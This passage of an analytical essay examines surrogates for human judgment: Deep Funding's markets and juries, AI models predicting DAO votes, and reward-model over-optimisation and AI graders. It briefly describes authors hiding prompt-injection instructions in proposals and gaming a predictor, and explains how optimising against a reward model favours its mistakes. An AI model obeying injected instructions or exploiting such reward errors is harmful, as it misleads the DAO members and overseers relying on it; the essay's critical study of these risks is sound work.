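*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, explains why the organisers then moved towards a prediction market. In a contest, model builders can improve their odds by submitting several different models under different names, since one might score well by luck. In a market, every prediction puts money at risk, so builders can't get extra chances for free. Traders can also stick to the projects they know about, while contest entrants have to supply weights for every project. The organisers hoped that recurring markets would need less manual work and keep the weights up to date.

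At the top level, every core project has its own token, which pays out the weight the jury gives that project. The weights add up to 1, so anyone can exchange $1 for a full set of tokens and sell the ones they think are overpriced. If a project's token costs 3 cents and the jury later gives the project a weight of 5%, the buyer makes 2 cents.

Another set of markets covers originality, the share of a project's money that it should keep instead of passing on to its dependencies. Each project has an UP token, which pays its originality score, and a DOWN token, which pays 1 minus the score. Suppose a project tries to keep all its money by buying its own UP tokens until they cost $1. If the jury then sets its originality at 80%, each UP token pays 80 cents. The project loses 20 cents on each one it bought at $1, and traders who bought DOWN tokens for almost nothing receive 20 cents per token.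 A third set of markets divides the rest of the project's money among its dependencies.

The jury might look at only some of the originality scores and dependencies. Traders don't know which, so Yeung and colleagues compare them to students who have to revise every topic because any could come up in the exam. If a market's price swings a lot, the organisers can send the project to the jury. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can also bet against it or pay for a jury evaluation. Yeung and colleagues expect paid evaluations to be rare, but the threat of one is supposed to be enough to discourage manipulation, much as Hanson's rare decisions are supposed to keep traders honest.

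They also argue that a market can be more accurate than the jury it predicts. Suppose a project's true share of the credit is w. The jury's estimate is w + b plus a random error, where b is the jury's average bias and the error depends on who happens to be judging. Traders can't predict the random error, so they leave it out of the price, just as Goldberg's models left out his psychologists' random errors. A trader who knows b will trade towards w + b, because that is what the token pays on average. But if the organisers hide who the jurors are, traders won't know b, and Yeung and colleagues expect the price to approach w.

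The argument about random error is sound, provided there are enough well-informed traders. The argument about bias is much weaker, because hiding the jurors' names conceals only their personal leanings. If most Ethereum experts overrate the kind of software they write themselves, traders can expect any jury to do the same. The organisers have also published 628 comparisons from the trial run, so traders can estimate the bias from past answers and would lose money by ignoring it.

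### What the trial cost

The trial run ended in late 2025 and covered 45 repositories. The organisers tested a contest and a market on the same jury data, about 700 comparisons by their count. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the contest drew 30 entries, and the organisers divided the money using the winning entry's weights.

Traders bet more than $10,000 in the market. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers call this good news, and it does show that people can make money by building models of the jury. But the final prices may still have been inaccurate, since a trader can profit by correcting an obvious mistake and still leave the price far from the jury's answer.

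A market like this also needs somebody to put up money for traders to trade against. The organisers provided about $44,000 and got back about $38,000. They describe the $6,000 difference as the price of the information, which assumes that trading moved the weights closer to the jury's. They could easily have checked this by using their own formula to score the starting weights and the final prices against the jury's comparisons. Without that check, we don't know whether the $6,000 bought any improvement in the weights.

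The organisers acknowledge that the weights also depend on the amount of money in the pool, which has nothing to do with how valuable the projects are. If they put in too much, trades barely move the prices and the weights stay close to where they began, but with too little, a small trade can move the weights a long way. The organisers are looking for a trading formula that would reduce the problem.

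### The $350,000 round

Gitcoin's next round, GG24, set aside $350,000 for Deep Funding to divide among 98 repositories. Of these, 44 came from the trial and one was Deep Funding's own, which the operators added by hand. The trial's winning model helped pick the other 53 and set the market's starting prices.

In the operators' example of how the three sets of markets combine, go-ethereum, a program that many computers on the network run, has a weight of 0.1 and is allocated $35,000. Its originality is 80%, so it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share $7,000. The actual weights were much smaller. At the time of the operators' update, Foundry, a set of programming tools, had the highest weight at 3.3%, and go-ethereum had 3.1%.

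Traders had bet only about $1,500 by then, so most weights had probably not moved far from the starting prices, which came from a model rather than from the informed traders the market was supposed to attract.

Thin trading also makes manipulation more tempting. The operators argue that a project that buys its own tokens just hands its money to better-informed traders, but the project could also gain funding. An extra percentage point of weight is worth $3,500, divided between the project and its dependencies. A project that keeps 80% of that would come out ahead if it lost less than $2,800 on the trades needed to get it. Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, warns in his notes, *Deep Funding*, that somebody might do this at the last minute, before others have time to respond. Under Gitcoin's rules for the round, the market's weights decide the payments, but an evaluator's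 judgment may replace them if the operators suspect manipulation or the price has been very volatile.

The operators planned to end the round after GG25, the next in the series, and then publish the jury's evaluations, settle the traders' profits and losses, and set the payments. People were still entering the accompanying model contest in April 2026, and by October nobody had posted a final allocation in the contest's forum thread.

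That thread, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, does contain some revealing results. One entrant gave every project a score by hand, guessing that a jury of Ethereum insiders would favour the network's basic software over tools for building applications. A formula then turned the scores into weights:

weight of project i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the project's score and T, the "temperature", controls how unequal the weights are. If two projects' scores differ by 10, the higher one gets 1.3 times the weight at T = 35 and 12 times the weight at T = 4. The entrant lowered T from 35 to 4 in steps, and each step improved the leaderboard result. At T = 4, Solidity had about 37% of the total weight, or roughly $130,000 of the $350,000.

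Earlier in the round, the market had given Solidity at most 3.1%. The contest and the market were supposed to predict the same jury, and at least one of them was badly wrong. The contest used the Huber loss, which reduced the effect of extreme answers compared with the squared rule, but its scoring still rewarded very unequal weights. If jurors exaggerate differences, as Niemerg thinks, models that copy the exaggeration will score well and a few projects will get most of the money.

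Another entrant classified the projects by type to predict their originality, then adjusted the scores over 22 submissions. The error fell from 0.219 to 0.152. Some of the improvement probably came from learning what jurors value, and some may have come from fitting the particular answers used for the leaderboard. The organisers were right to keep back part of the trial's jury data for the final ranking, and they say they have more in reserve.

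A third entrant submitted a working program with a placeholder where the model should have been. It calculated each comparison from a hash of the projects' names, which is much the same as choosing at random. The entrant was open about this and meant other people to add a real model. A good jury sample should give such an entry almost no weight. But another entrant found that the 627 comparisons available for training covered only 43 of the 98 projects. For the other 55, entrants had to guess from similar projects or from figures such as how many programmers had bookmarked the code.

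### Finding enough jurors

For GG24, Niemerg built a new voting app called Verdict, open to anyone with a name registered on the Ethereum Name Service. He announced it in December 2025, and Buterin shared the post, which brought plenty of visitors. After about three months, some 50 people had logged in and about 20 had finished all the questions. Gitcoin's summary of the round gives a higher count, with about 50 evaluators making around 500 evaluations.

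Some of Niemerg's ideas for better questions didn't work. Comparisons between projects of similar value are the most informative, so he had thought of asking jurors to name a project about as valuable as a given one. They found this harder than comparing two random projects, because they had to search the whole list. They also disliked naming the least valuable project, and he dropped that question. They did like the short AI-written descriptions of each project. (The app also showed them an AI model's suggested answer, which makes their answers less independent of the models they are supposed to judge.)

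The best information about dependencies came from Mehta's meetings with the programmers who maintain a project. Hardly anyone supplied it on their own. Showing maintainers a list already ranked by AI made the job much easier, and they typically had to correct only four to seven entries, but someone still had to arrange the meeting.

Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle was motivation. Traders can earn money for predicting the jurors' judgments, while the jurors earn nothing. He recommends funding a project only if someone connected with it has completed the evaluation. That would produce at least 98 jurors who know the software well, but every juror would have a financial interest in the result. Even if jurors never rated their own projects, they could still mark down their closest rivals.

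A committee of three also reads the evaluations and accepts only those with a good explanation. Its members are Mehta, who is also one of the round's operators, and two people from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects are among those in the round. Because the committee can discard evaluations, it has a good deal of control over what the models and traders are predicting. The operators say that it holds significant power, call the arrangement a stopgap, and have asked for suggestions. Publishing both the rejected and the accepted evaluations would let outsiders see whether the committee had favoured anyone.

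### Whether the weights are any good

When the operators wrote their update, they had 200 comparisons between core projects. Each comparison involves two projects, so the average project appeared in about four. If every answer gives a fivefold difference and jurors disagree as often as they did in the trial, four comparisons determine a project's weight only to within a factor of about two. Roughly, a project allocated $3,500 might have received $1,700 or $7,200 from a different set of equally good jurors. The operators say they care more about well-explained judgments than about numbers, and they want to focus on the top ten projects, which receive more money than the other 88 combined. Both priorities are sensible, but neither makes up for having so few comparisons.

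Gasquez's more basic objection is that Deep Funding has no test of whether its weights are good. An image classifier can be scored on how often it names the right object, and he asks what the equivalent would be here. A model can match the jury perfectly and still divide the money badly. He wants the organisers to make falsifiable claims about why their method is better.

Changing the formula can also move large sums between projects without any juror changing an answer. In the pilot, which used the Huber loss, the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the weight, which jurors themselves didn't find reasonable. Gasquez says there is no clear process for deciding who chooses the formula. He suggests asking jurors only which project is more valuable, or fixing the list of payments in advance and letting models predict only the ranking. The operators have considered dropping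 the "how many times" question but kept it, partly because they feared that without it the money would spread too evenly and projects could gain by splitting their code into several repositories.

Fixing the payments in advance would stop a single extreme answer from taking a quarter of the money, but someone would have to choose how much each rank receives. The operators often assume Zipf's law, under which the second project gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. With 128 projects, the first would receive about 18% of the money. That may fairly describe how value is distributed in software, but the organisers would be making that judgment instead of the jury.

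Gasquez also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jury's comparisons. Niemerg answers that a market needs less jury data, because traders keep adjusting all the prices while the jury settles only some of them, and that the crowd may know things the jury doesn't. This answer is stronger for the dependencies than for the core projects. GG24 has almost 3,700 links between projects and their dependencies, and the jury had made only 240 comparisons among them, so the rest have to be estimated some other way. For the 98 core projects, a few hundred more comparisons might improve the weights more than a market would. Gasquez adds that the market rewards traders more for arriving early than for having a good model, since the first trader can profit from the obvious mistakes.

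It also isn't clear that many funders want this. A commenter on the GG23 retrospective had seen no demand for simulated rounds and said the real test was whether people would pay for them. Mehta agreed that this was the hard question, but said demand was difficult to test because money for such projects had dried up. He added that data scientists at least seemed to enjoy the contests, although they might stop taking part without prizes.

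Most of the money so far has come from people close to the project. According to *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification*, Buterin committed $175,000 to the part of GG24 that included Deep Funding, and the Ethereum Foundation, where Mehta works, committed $55,000 for its running costs. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that Buterin thinks the instincts behind Deep Funding are right but its structure needs to change.

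## Predicting how a DAO will vote

Deep Funding's organisers had to recruit jurors and collected a few hundred comparisons. A DAO that already votes on its business has a much longer record. Many DAOs vote on the website Snapshot, which publishes proposals, individual votes and results, so researchers can test a surrogate on thousands of real decisions.

### How a DAO votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. An eligible member posts a proposal, the community debates it on a forum, and the token holders vote. Votes normally count in proportion to tokens, so somebody with 10,000 tokens has as much say as 100 people with 100 each. The proposal passes if enough of the votes support it and the number of tokens voted reaches a minimum, called the quorum. A program on the blockchain may then carry out the decision automatically, but after a Snapshot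 vote trusted members usually do it.

Turnout is often well below 10% of eligible members. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites analyses showing that in many DAOs fewer than ten holders have over half the voting power. Members without time to vote can delegate their tokens, but they then have little influence over individual decisions, and a few delegates become very powerful.

Many of the proposals are also technical. Of the 3,383 that Capponi and colleagues collected, 781 dealt with settings such as how much a user may borrow against an asset. Few members can judge whether that limit should be 75% or 80%. If a model could reliably predict such votes, members could save their attention for proposals they care about.

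### DAO-AI

Capponi and colleagues tested this on past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, which runs a lending service, and Uniswap, which runs an exchange. Their system, DAO-AI, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date. For each proposal, it collected the text, the votes so far, the tone of the forum discussion and the results of similar proposals. It also collected the token's price and the amount of money deposited with the service, from three days before the voting period to three days after. The model then chose one of the voting options and gave a reason.

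DAO-AI chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, although it was not trained to copy these DAOs' decisions. It was instructed to choose the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, whatever the voters wanted.

The researchers also measured how much support the model's choice had among the voters. The token-weighted measure is

A = (voting power that chose the model's option) / (all voting power cast)

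and the headcount measure does the same with people. Suppose three voters hold 70, 20 and 10 tokens, and only the largest votes yes. If the model says yes, it scores 0.70 by tokens and 0.33 by headcount. Across all proposals, both measures averaged 0.91.

Having the votes so far gives the model an advantage, and some of the statistics describing the voting pattern even used the winning option's final total. So the researchers also ran the model with only the information available when each proposal was posted, and agreement fell only slightly, to 91.7%. The two runs gave different answers on 134 proposals, and the later information produced a net gain of only about 26 correct answers.

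This doesn't rule out that information about the results was in the model's training data. GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, and several of these DAOs had been voting publicly for years by then. Capponi and colleagues report no check for this, and hiding the running tally wouldn't remove what the model had learned in training. A simple test would be to compare its agreement on proposals from before and after October 2023.

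They also say that the model outperforms the average human voter, who sided with the winning option 76.6% of the time, averaged across people who voted at least five times. Their breakdown by type of proposal implies about 88% for humans, and another comparison, weighted by tokens, gives 90.8% for humans and 91.2% for the model. The gap therefore ranges from less than half a point to 16 points, depending on how the average is taken. Also, a voter who opposes a popular proposal is expressing a preference, not making a prediction error.

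The breakdown shows where the model went wrong:

| Type of vote | Proposals | Model chose the winner | Approximate misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, "change" | 2,553 | 99.1% | 23 |
| Yes or no, "no change" | 398 | 63.7% | 144 |
| Several options, "change" | 360 | 89.1% | 39 |
| Several options, "no change" | 71 | 35.7% | 46 |

The paper doesn't make clear what "no change" means. According to a note, the label depends on whether the proposal calls for a change to the protocol, but the tables' titles refer to the type or direction of the decision. If "no change" means that the DAO rejected the proposal, the model correctly predicted about 254 of the 398 rejections in the yes-or-no votes and wrongly predicted rejection for only 23 proposals. Kappa would then be about 0.72, a strong result. If the label describes the proposal's content, the results don't show how many rejections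 the model caught, because the paper gives no overall count of rejections.

The model did much worse on close votes, choosing the winner in 54.2% of the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. With so few proposals, the true rate could be between about 46% and 62%. The winning option in this subset averaged only 37% of the voting power, which is a little odd because three-quarters of the votes were yes-or-no. Abstentions might explain some of that, as might proposals that got the most votes but missed the quorum.

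Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the token's price rose after the votes. In most categories it rose about half the time, both for the options the model supported and for those the DAOs chose. They take this as a sign that the model's choices make economic sense. But the model and the DAOs made the same choice on 92.5% of proposals, so the two sets of price changes were bound to be similar.

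### What always voting yes would score

A program that always predicts approval, like the surrogate that passed every grant application, would be right 95% of the time for a DAO that passes 95% of its proposals. A predictor of DAO votes should therefore at least beat this program, and anyone judging the predictor needs to know how often DAOs reject proposals.

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) has the best data, covering 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. The researchers asked language models whether a proposal's wording invited readers to vote a particular way, and counted each invitation as a prediction that this side would win. One table lists these "predictions" next to the winners, but it isn't a forecasting test. GPT-4o found wording that favoured rejection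 in just 31 proposals, which doesn't show how many rejections it could have forecast.

The column of winners contains real results. Among the proposals that GPT-4o reviewed, approval won 40,070 times and rejection 5,376 times, so always predicting approval would have been right 88% of the time. The rate is almost the same in the samples that the other models reviewed. The 92.5% in Capponi and colleagues' study is a modest improvement on that, although the eight DAOs it covered may have had a different approval rate.

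Jansen and Verdot report enough detail for a proper comparison. They tested three OpenAI models on 102 decisions by PowerDAO, which had approved 70 proposals and rejected 32. The models scored "yes" and "no" against a fixed list of weighted criteria, and the option with the higher total became the prediction. They assumed that approving a proposal the DAO had rejected was ten times as bad as the reverse. The rows for always saying yes and always saying no are calculated from their counts.

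| | Agreement | Rejections caught (of 32) | Approvals missed (of 70) | Kappa | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes | 68.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 12 | 14 | 0.18 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 24 | 38 | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 29 | 46 | 0.18 | 76 |
| Always no | 31.4% | 32 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Approving every proposal would have matched the DAO's decisions more often than any of the models did. The newer models agreed with the DAO less often than the older ones and scored better on cost, but kappa hardly changed, so the main difference is that they were stricter. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5 may be preferable where wrong approvals are expensive, but rejecting every proposal would have scored slightly better than GPT-5 on their cost formula. These models judged proposals on their merits and weren't trained on PowerDAO's past votes, so a model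 built to predict the votes might do better.

Another problem for a model trained on past votes is that results are associated with how the proposal's author votes. Balietti and colleagues found that the option the author votes for gets a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Where they could separate out the author's own tokens, these explained about a third of the advantage. The rest came from other voters, who may trust the author's expertise or follow a vote they can see. Authors may also propose things that people already want.

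The surrogate would learn to match the author's position in all of these cases. If voters had mostly deferred to authors without reading the proposals, an accurate surrogate would reproduce their votes, and authors would in effect approve their own proposals.

### A model for each voter

In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each member a personal AI model instead of building one model of the DAO. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that the model would learn from its owner's writing and stated values, vote on routine matters, and ask its owner about important or unclear ones. Buterin considers it dystopian for AI to become the government, but thinks AI could help people who don't have time to study thousands of proposals. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) had already argued for "voting avatars" that would act as people's proxies.

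Predicting each member's vote and adding up the predictions can give a different result from predicting the total directly, even if both methods are accurate. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members with one token each. Only 100 vote, and 70 of them vote yes, so a model of the total should predict that the proposal passes. But if only 40% of the other 900 members would support it, models of all 1,000 members would predict 430 yes votes and 570 no votes, and the proposal would fail. The DAO's past results are a poor test of these individual models because they leave out the views of members who didn't vote.

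*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes a system that fills in only the missing votes. It uses the options each person approved in the past to estimate how much they care about qualities such as cost-effectiveness and feasibility. When that person doesn't vote, the system predicts which options they would approve and adds those approvals to the count.

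Mistakes about individual voters can cancel out. Suppose 55% of 10,000 equal voters support a proposal and each personal model is right 70% of the time. The expected yes vote is then 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52%. If the mistakes are independent, the proposal still almost certainly passes. But in a DAO where ten people hold half the tokens, mistakes by a few models can decide the result.

A bias shared by all the models doesn't cancel out when their votes are added up. Suppose only 45% of voters support the proposal, and the models are right about 90% of supporters but only 70% of opponents. The models will cast 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57% of their votes for yes, and adding more voters won't correct the error. Personal models built on the same language model could easily share such a bias. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, nearly always gave less varied answers than the people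 they imitated.

The evidence on real political choices is somewhat encouraging. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers in Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Six language models, all now old, learned from some of these choices and predicted others better than a rule that left-wing people always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing people the other's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people also estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. This supports using models to supplement real votes, which is a smaller step than replacing them.

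Researchers have studied a similar idea under the name virtual democracy. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes it as learning the preferences of the people affected, predicting what each would want in a new case, and combining the predictions with a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) applied this to ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, and Lee and colleagues (2019) applied it to the distribution of donated food, in a system called WeBuildAI. Another group applied it to kidney exchanges. Nobody could hold a real vote in the moment before a car crash, so the alternative to prediction there is a rule written in advance, whereas a DAO can usually wait a week for its members to vote.

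Keeping a separate model for each member also lets the designers choose how to combine the predicted votes. If 60% of members always want one kind of project and 40% another, a single model of the majority will pick the 60%'s choice every time. With separate models, a proportional rule could give the minority about four decisions in ten. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. Each person had made only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate personal model, so the experiment used one model per country. Many DAO members vote so rarely that their personal models would also be inaccurate.

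### Can a forecast replace the vote?

Someone who wants a DAO to act on forecasts might argue as follows:

1. The DAO should do what its members would choose in a vote.
2. A vote matters only because it reveals that choice.
3. A sufficiently accurate forecast reveals it too, at much lower cost.
4. The DAO may therefore act on the forecast without holding the vote.

The evidence so far doesn't show that forecasts are accurate enough. DAO-AI was right 99% of the time on one large group of proposals but about half the time on close votes. A DAO would therefore also need to know in advance which votes will be close.

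Even a perfect forecast might not be enough to replace a DAO's vote, because voting does more than reveal what members want. A pollster who could always predict the winner of an election still couldn't appoint the president. A vote also gives the decision authority, and members who lose may accept the result partly because they had a chance to take part.

Defenders can reply that most DAO members don't vote anyway. A DAO could also hold a real vote on whether to let a predictor settle certain kinds of proposal, just as shareholders let managers make most decisions. I think this works if the permission is limited and members can withdraw it. But the predictor's authority would then come from the permission, not its accuracy, since members could also authorise a coin toss. The case for personal models is stronger, because each owner can decide whether to use one and can overrule it.

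BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a pitch for a rival voting project, objects that people should express their values directly instead of having a machine interpret them. But participants in its own project are expected to make seven decisions a day, and DAO members are already short of time.

A right of appeal would help members who object to a predicted result. Some DAOs already have an objection period, when members can appeal a decision or leave before it takes effect. A DAO could announce the predicted result and hold a real vote if the holders of 1% of the tokens asked for one within a week. But if nobody asks for a vote, that may only mean that nobody read the proposal. A large holder could also demand a vote alone, while small holders would have to organise.

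Another objection is that debate changes people's minds. DAO-AI doesn't settle this. Its model changed its choice on only 4% of proposals when it saw the later discussion and votes, but that figure measures how much the discussion affected the model, not the members. Balietti and colleagues also point out that authors often revise or abandon proposals after forum discussions and informal polls, before any formal vote. Snapshot's records leave out the proposals abandoned at that stage.

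If a DAO kept the debate but replaced the vote with a model's prediction, members would have less reason to argue once the prediction had settled the outcome. Holding real votes on a random sample of proposals would preserve some of that incentive, as long as nobody knew in advance which ones would be chosen.

People can also learn to exploit a predictor. A proposal's author with access to the model, or a good imitation of it, can privately test a thousand versions and submit the one it rates highest, which isn't possible with human voters. Authors can also hide instructions to the model in the text (prompt injection). Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on language models that summarise a group's views, using material from a 2023 experiment in Britain. The attacks' success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the style of argument. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026)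 reviewed 118 academic papers and found no systematic security analysis of AI agents as participants in running blockchains.

Honest authors might also change their behaviour. They currently have a reason to drop weak proposals, because these might fail in public. If the predictor approves nearly everything, they will submit more weak proposals, and the predictor's record on proposals that authors had already filtered will be a poor guide to how it handles the new ones.

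Holding real votes on randomly chosen proposals helps measure the predictor's accuracy but does little to deter people from tricking it. If a DAO holds real votes on 5% of its proposals, an author who tricks the predictor into approving a $10,000 grant keeps the money 95% of the time. To make the trick unprofitable, the DAO would have to demand a deposit of about $190,000, which no honest applicant would pay, and keep it whenever a real vote rejected the proposal. Measuring accuracy this way is also slow. A DAO with 100 proposals a year would hold five random votes, and if the predictor is wrong 5% of the time, those votes would reveal one mistake every four years on average.

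The most practical safeguard is to use the predictor only for minor matters, where a mistake would do little harm. Someone must still decide what counts as minor, and proposers could split a $100,000 request into ten small ones unless the DAO also limits the total. Changes to technical settings need particular care. Xia and colleagues describe how a misconfigured oracle, which supplies outside data such as prices, cost the lending service Moonwell $1.78 million. Most members may mistake a proposal to change such a setting for a routine one, and a model trained on their votes may repeat the error.

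## Reward models and AI graders: when the surrogate becomes a training target

Companies that train language models first train a reward model, a surrogate for people's judgments of a model's answers. They then train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is much like cheating by testing a thousand versions of a DAO proposal on a predictor and submitting the one it rates highest, except that reward models are meant to be used this way.

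Using the surrogate as a training target makes its mistakes much more dangerous. Applicants to St George's couldn't try out different applications on the school's program, so they ran into its mistakes only by chance. A language model in training may produce millions of answers, and the training reinforces those the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A reward model could match people's judgments on about 95% of ordinary answers and still be wrong about most of the answers that training comes to favor. Byrnes had the same worry about Christiano's proposals.

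### How people's choices become scores

As in Deep Funding, the raw data are usually comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model that engineers have altered to output a single number, its score for an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

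If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the person picked B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than others, but it may still not be good enough to use.

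Engineers then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, training updates the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a surrogate before the optimisation does harm. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the panel. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices, then optimised a language model against them. Because the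 gold model could score any answer cheaply, they could track its score throughout the optimisation.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation.

| Answers to choose from | Answer the small model picked | Small model's score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
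| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model picked the right answer when it had ten to choose from. When it had a hundred, it picked a wrong answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the right one. Results for a single question are much noisier than an average over many, as the dip at the end shows.

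To compare results, the researchers needed a measure of how far the optimised model had moved from the original. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and average over all its answers. The distance d is the square root of this:

d = √KL

For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. They set the gold scores so that the original model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Two formulas then fitted the average gold score R:

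- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Take α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, which are made-up values. The peak is then at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 2.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.75. That distance corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from 60,000 gives a d of 3.16 and a gold score of about 0.70, so more than forty times as much work produces a slightly worse answer. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, that is a score of about 1.5 at d = 7.4. (Reinforcement learning uses up much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the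 same improvement, so the two distances aren't comparable.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

They also explain why the gold score falls instead of just levelling off. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus random noise with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point above average in the panel's opinion, because half the apparent advantage is luck. Picking a higher-scoring answer still helps on average, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall.

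They attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimised model will then write answers far longer than any the panel compared. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them led to a smaller fall. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

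The experiment leaves out the gap between people's recorded choices and what they want, which a real reward model would inherit.

### What later work adds

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fall. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

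Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand.

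The best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question, and the comparisons can't be used to find an answer better than the best of those. A limit on K similarly restricts how selective the model can be. The lower of these two limits determines the possible gain, so once the comparisons set the lower limit, moving the model further is pointless.

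Adding more labels does little to fix the problem. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the best gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. The pattern also held when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

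*Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that a reward model should be judged on how well it tells excellent answers from merely good ones, not on its average accuracy, because optimisation soon leaves only answers near the top. A model with high average accuracy can still be weak there, and Rorer's linear copies of simulated decision-makers had a similar weakness.

### Graders that stand in for professionals

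Many current systems replace the learned score with a language model that checks an answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Companies also use these graders to measure how well their models do professional work, so it matters how closely the graders agree with professionals.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, and the grader was originally GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that this grader matched physicians with a macro F1 of 0.709, roughly as well as physicians matched one another. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds, and macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met".

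That choice of measure is sensible. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time and agreed with one another only about 78% of the time, so on plain agreement a grader that always said "met" would look almost as good as a physician. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. (The physicians' kappa, calculated from the same figures, is just under 0.4.)

The check also covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer gives a clear emergency referral. Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for one specific conversation each, and the check doesn't measure how well the grader applies those.

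Choosing better physicians probably wouldn't increase agreement much. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, while 82% depended on neither the physician nor the criterion. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing information might help a little, although its absence explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

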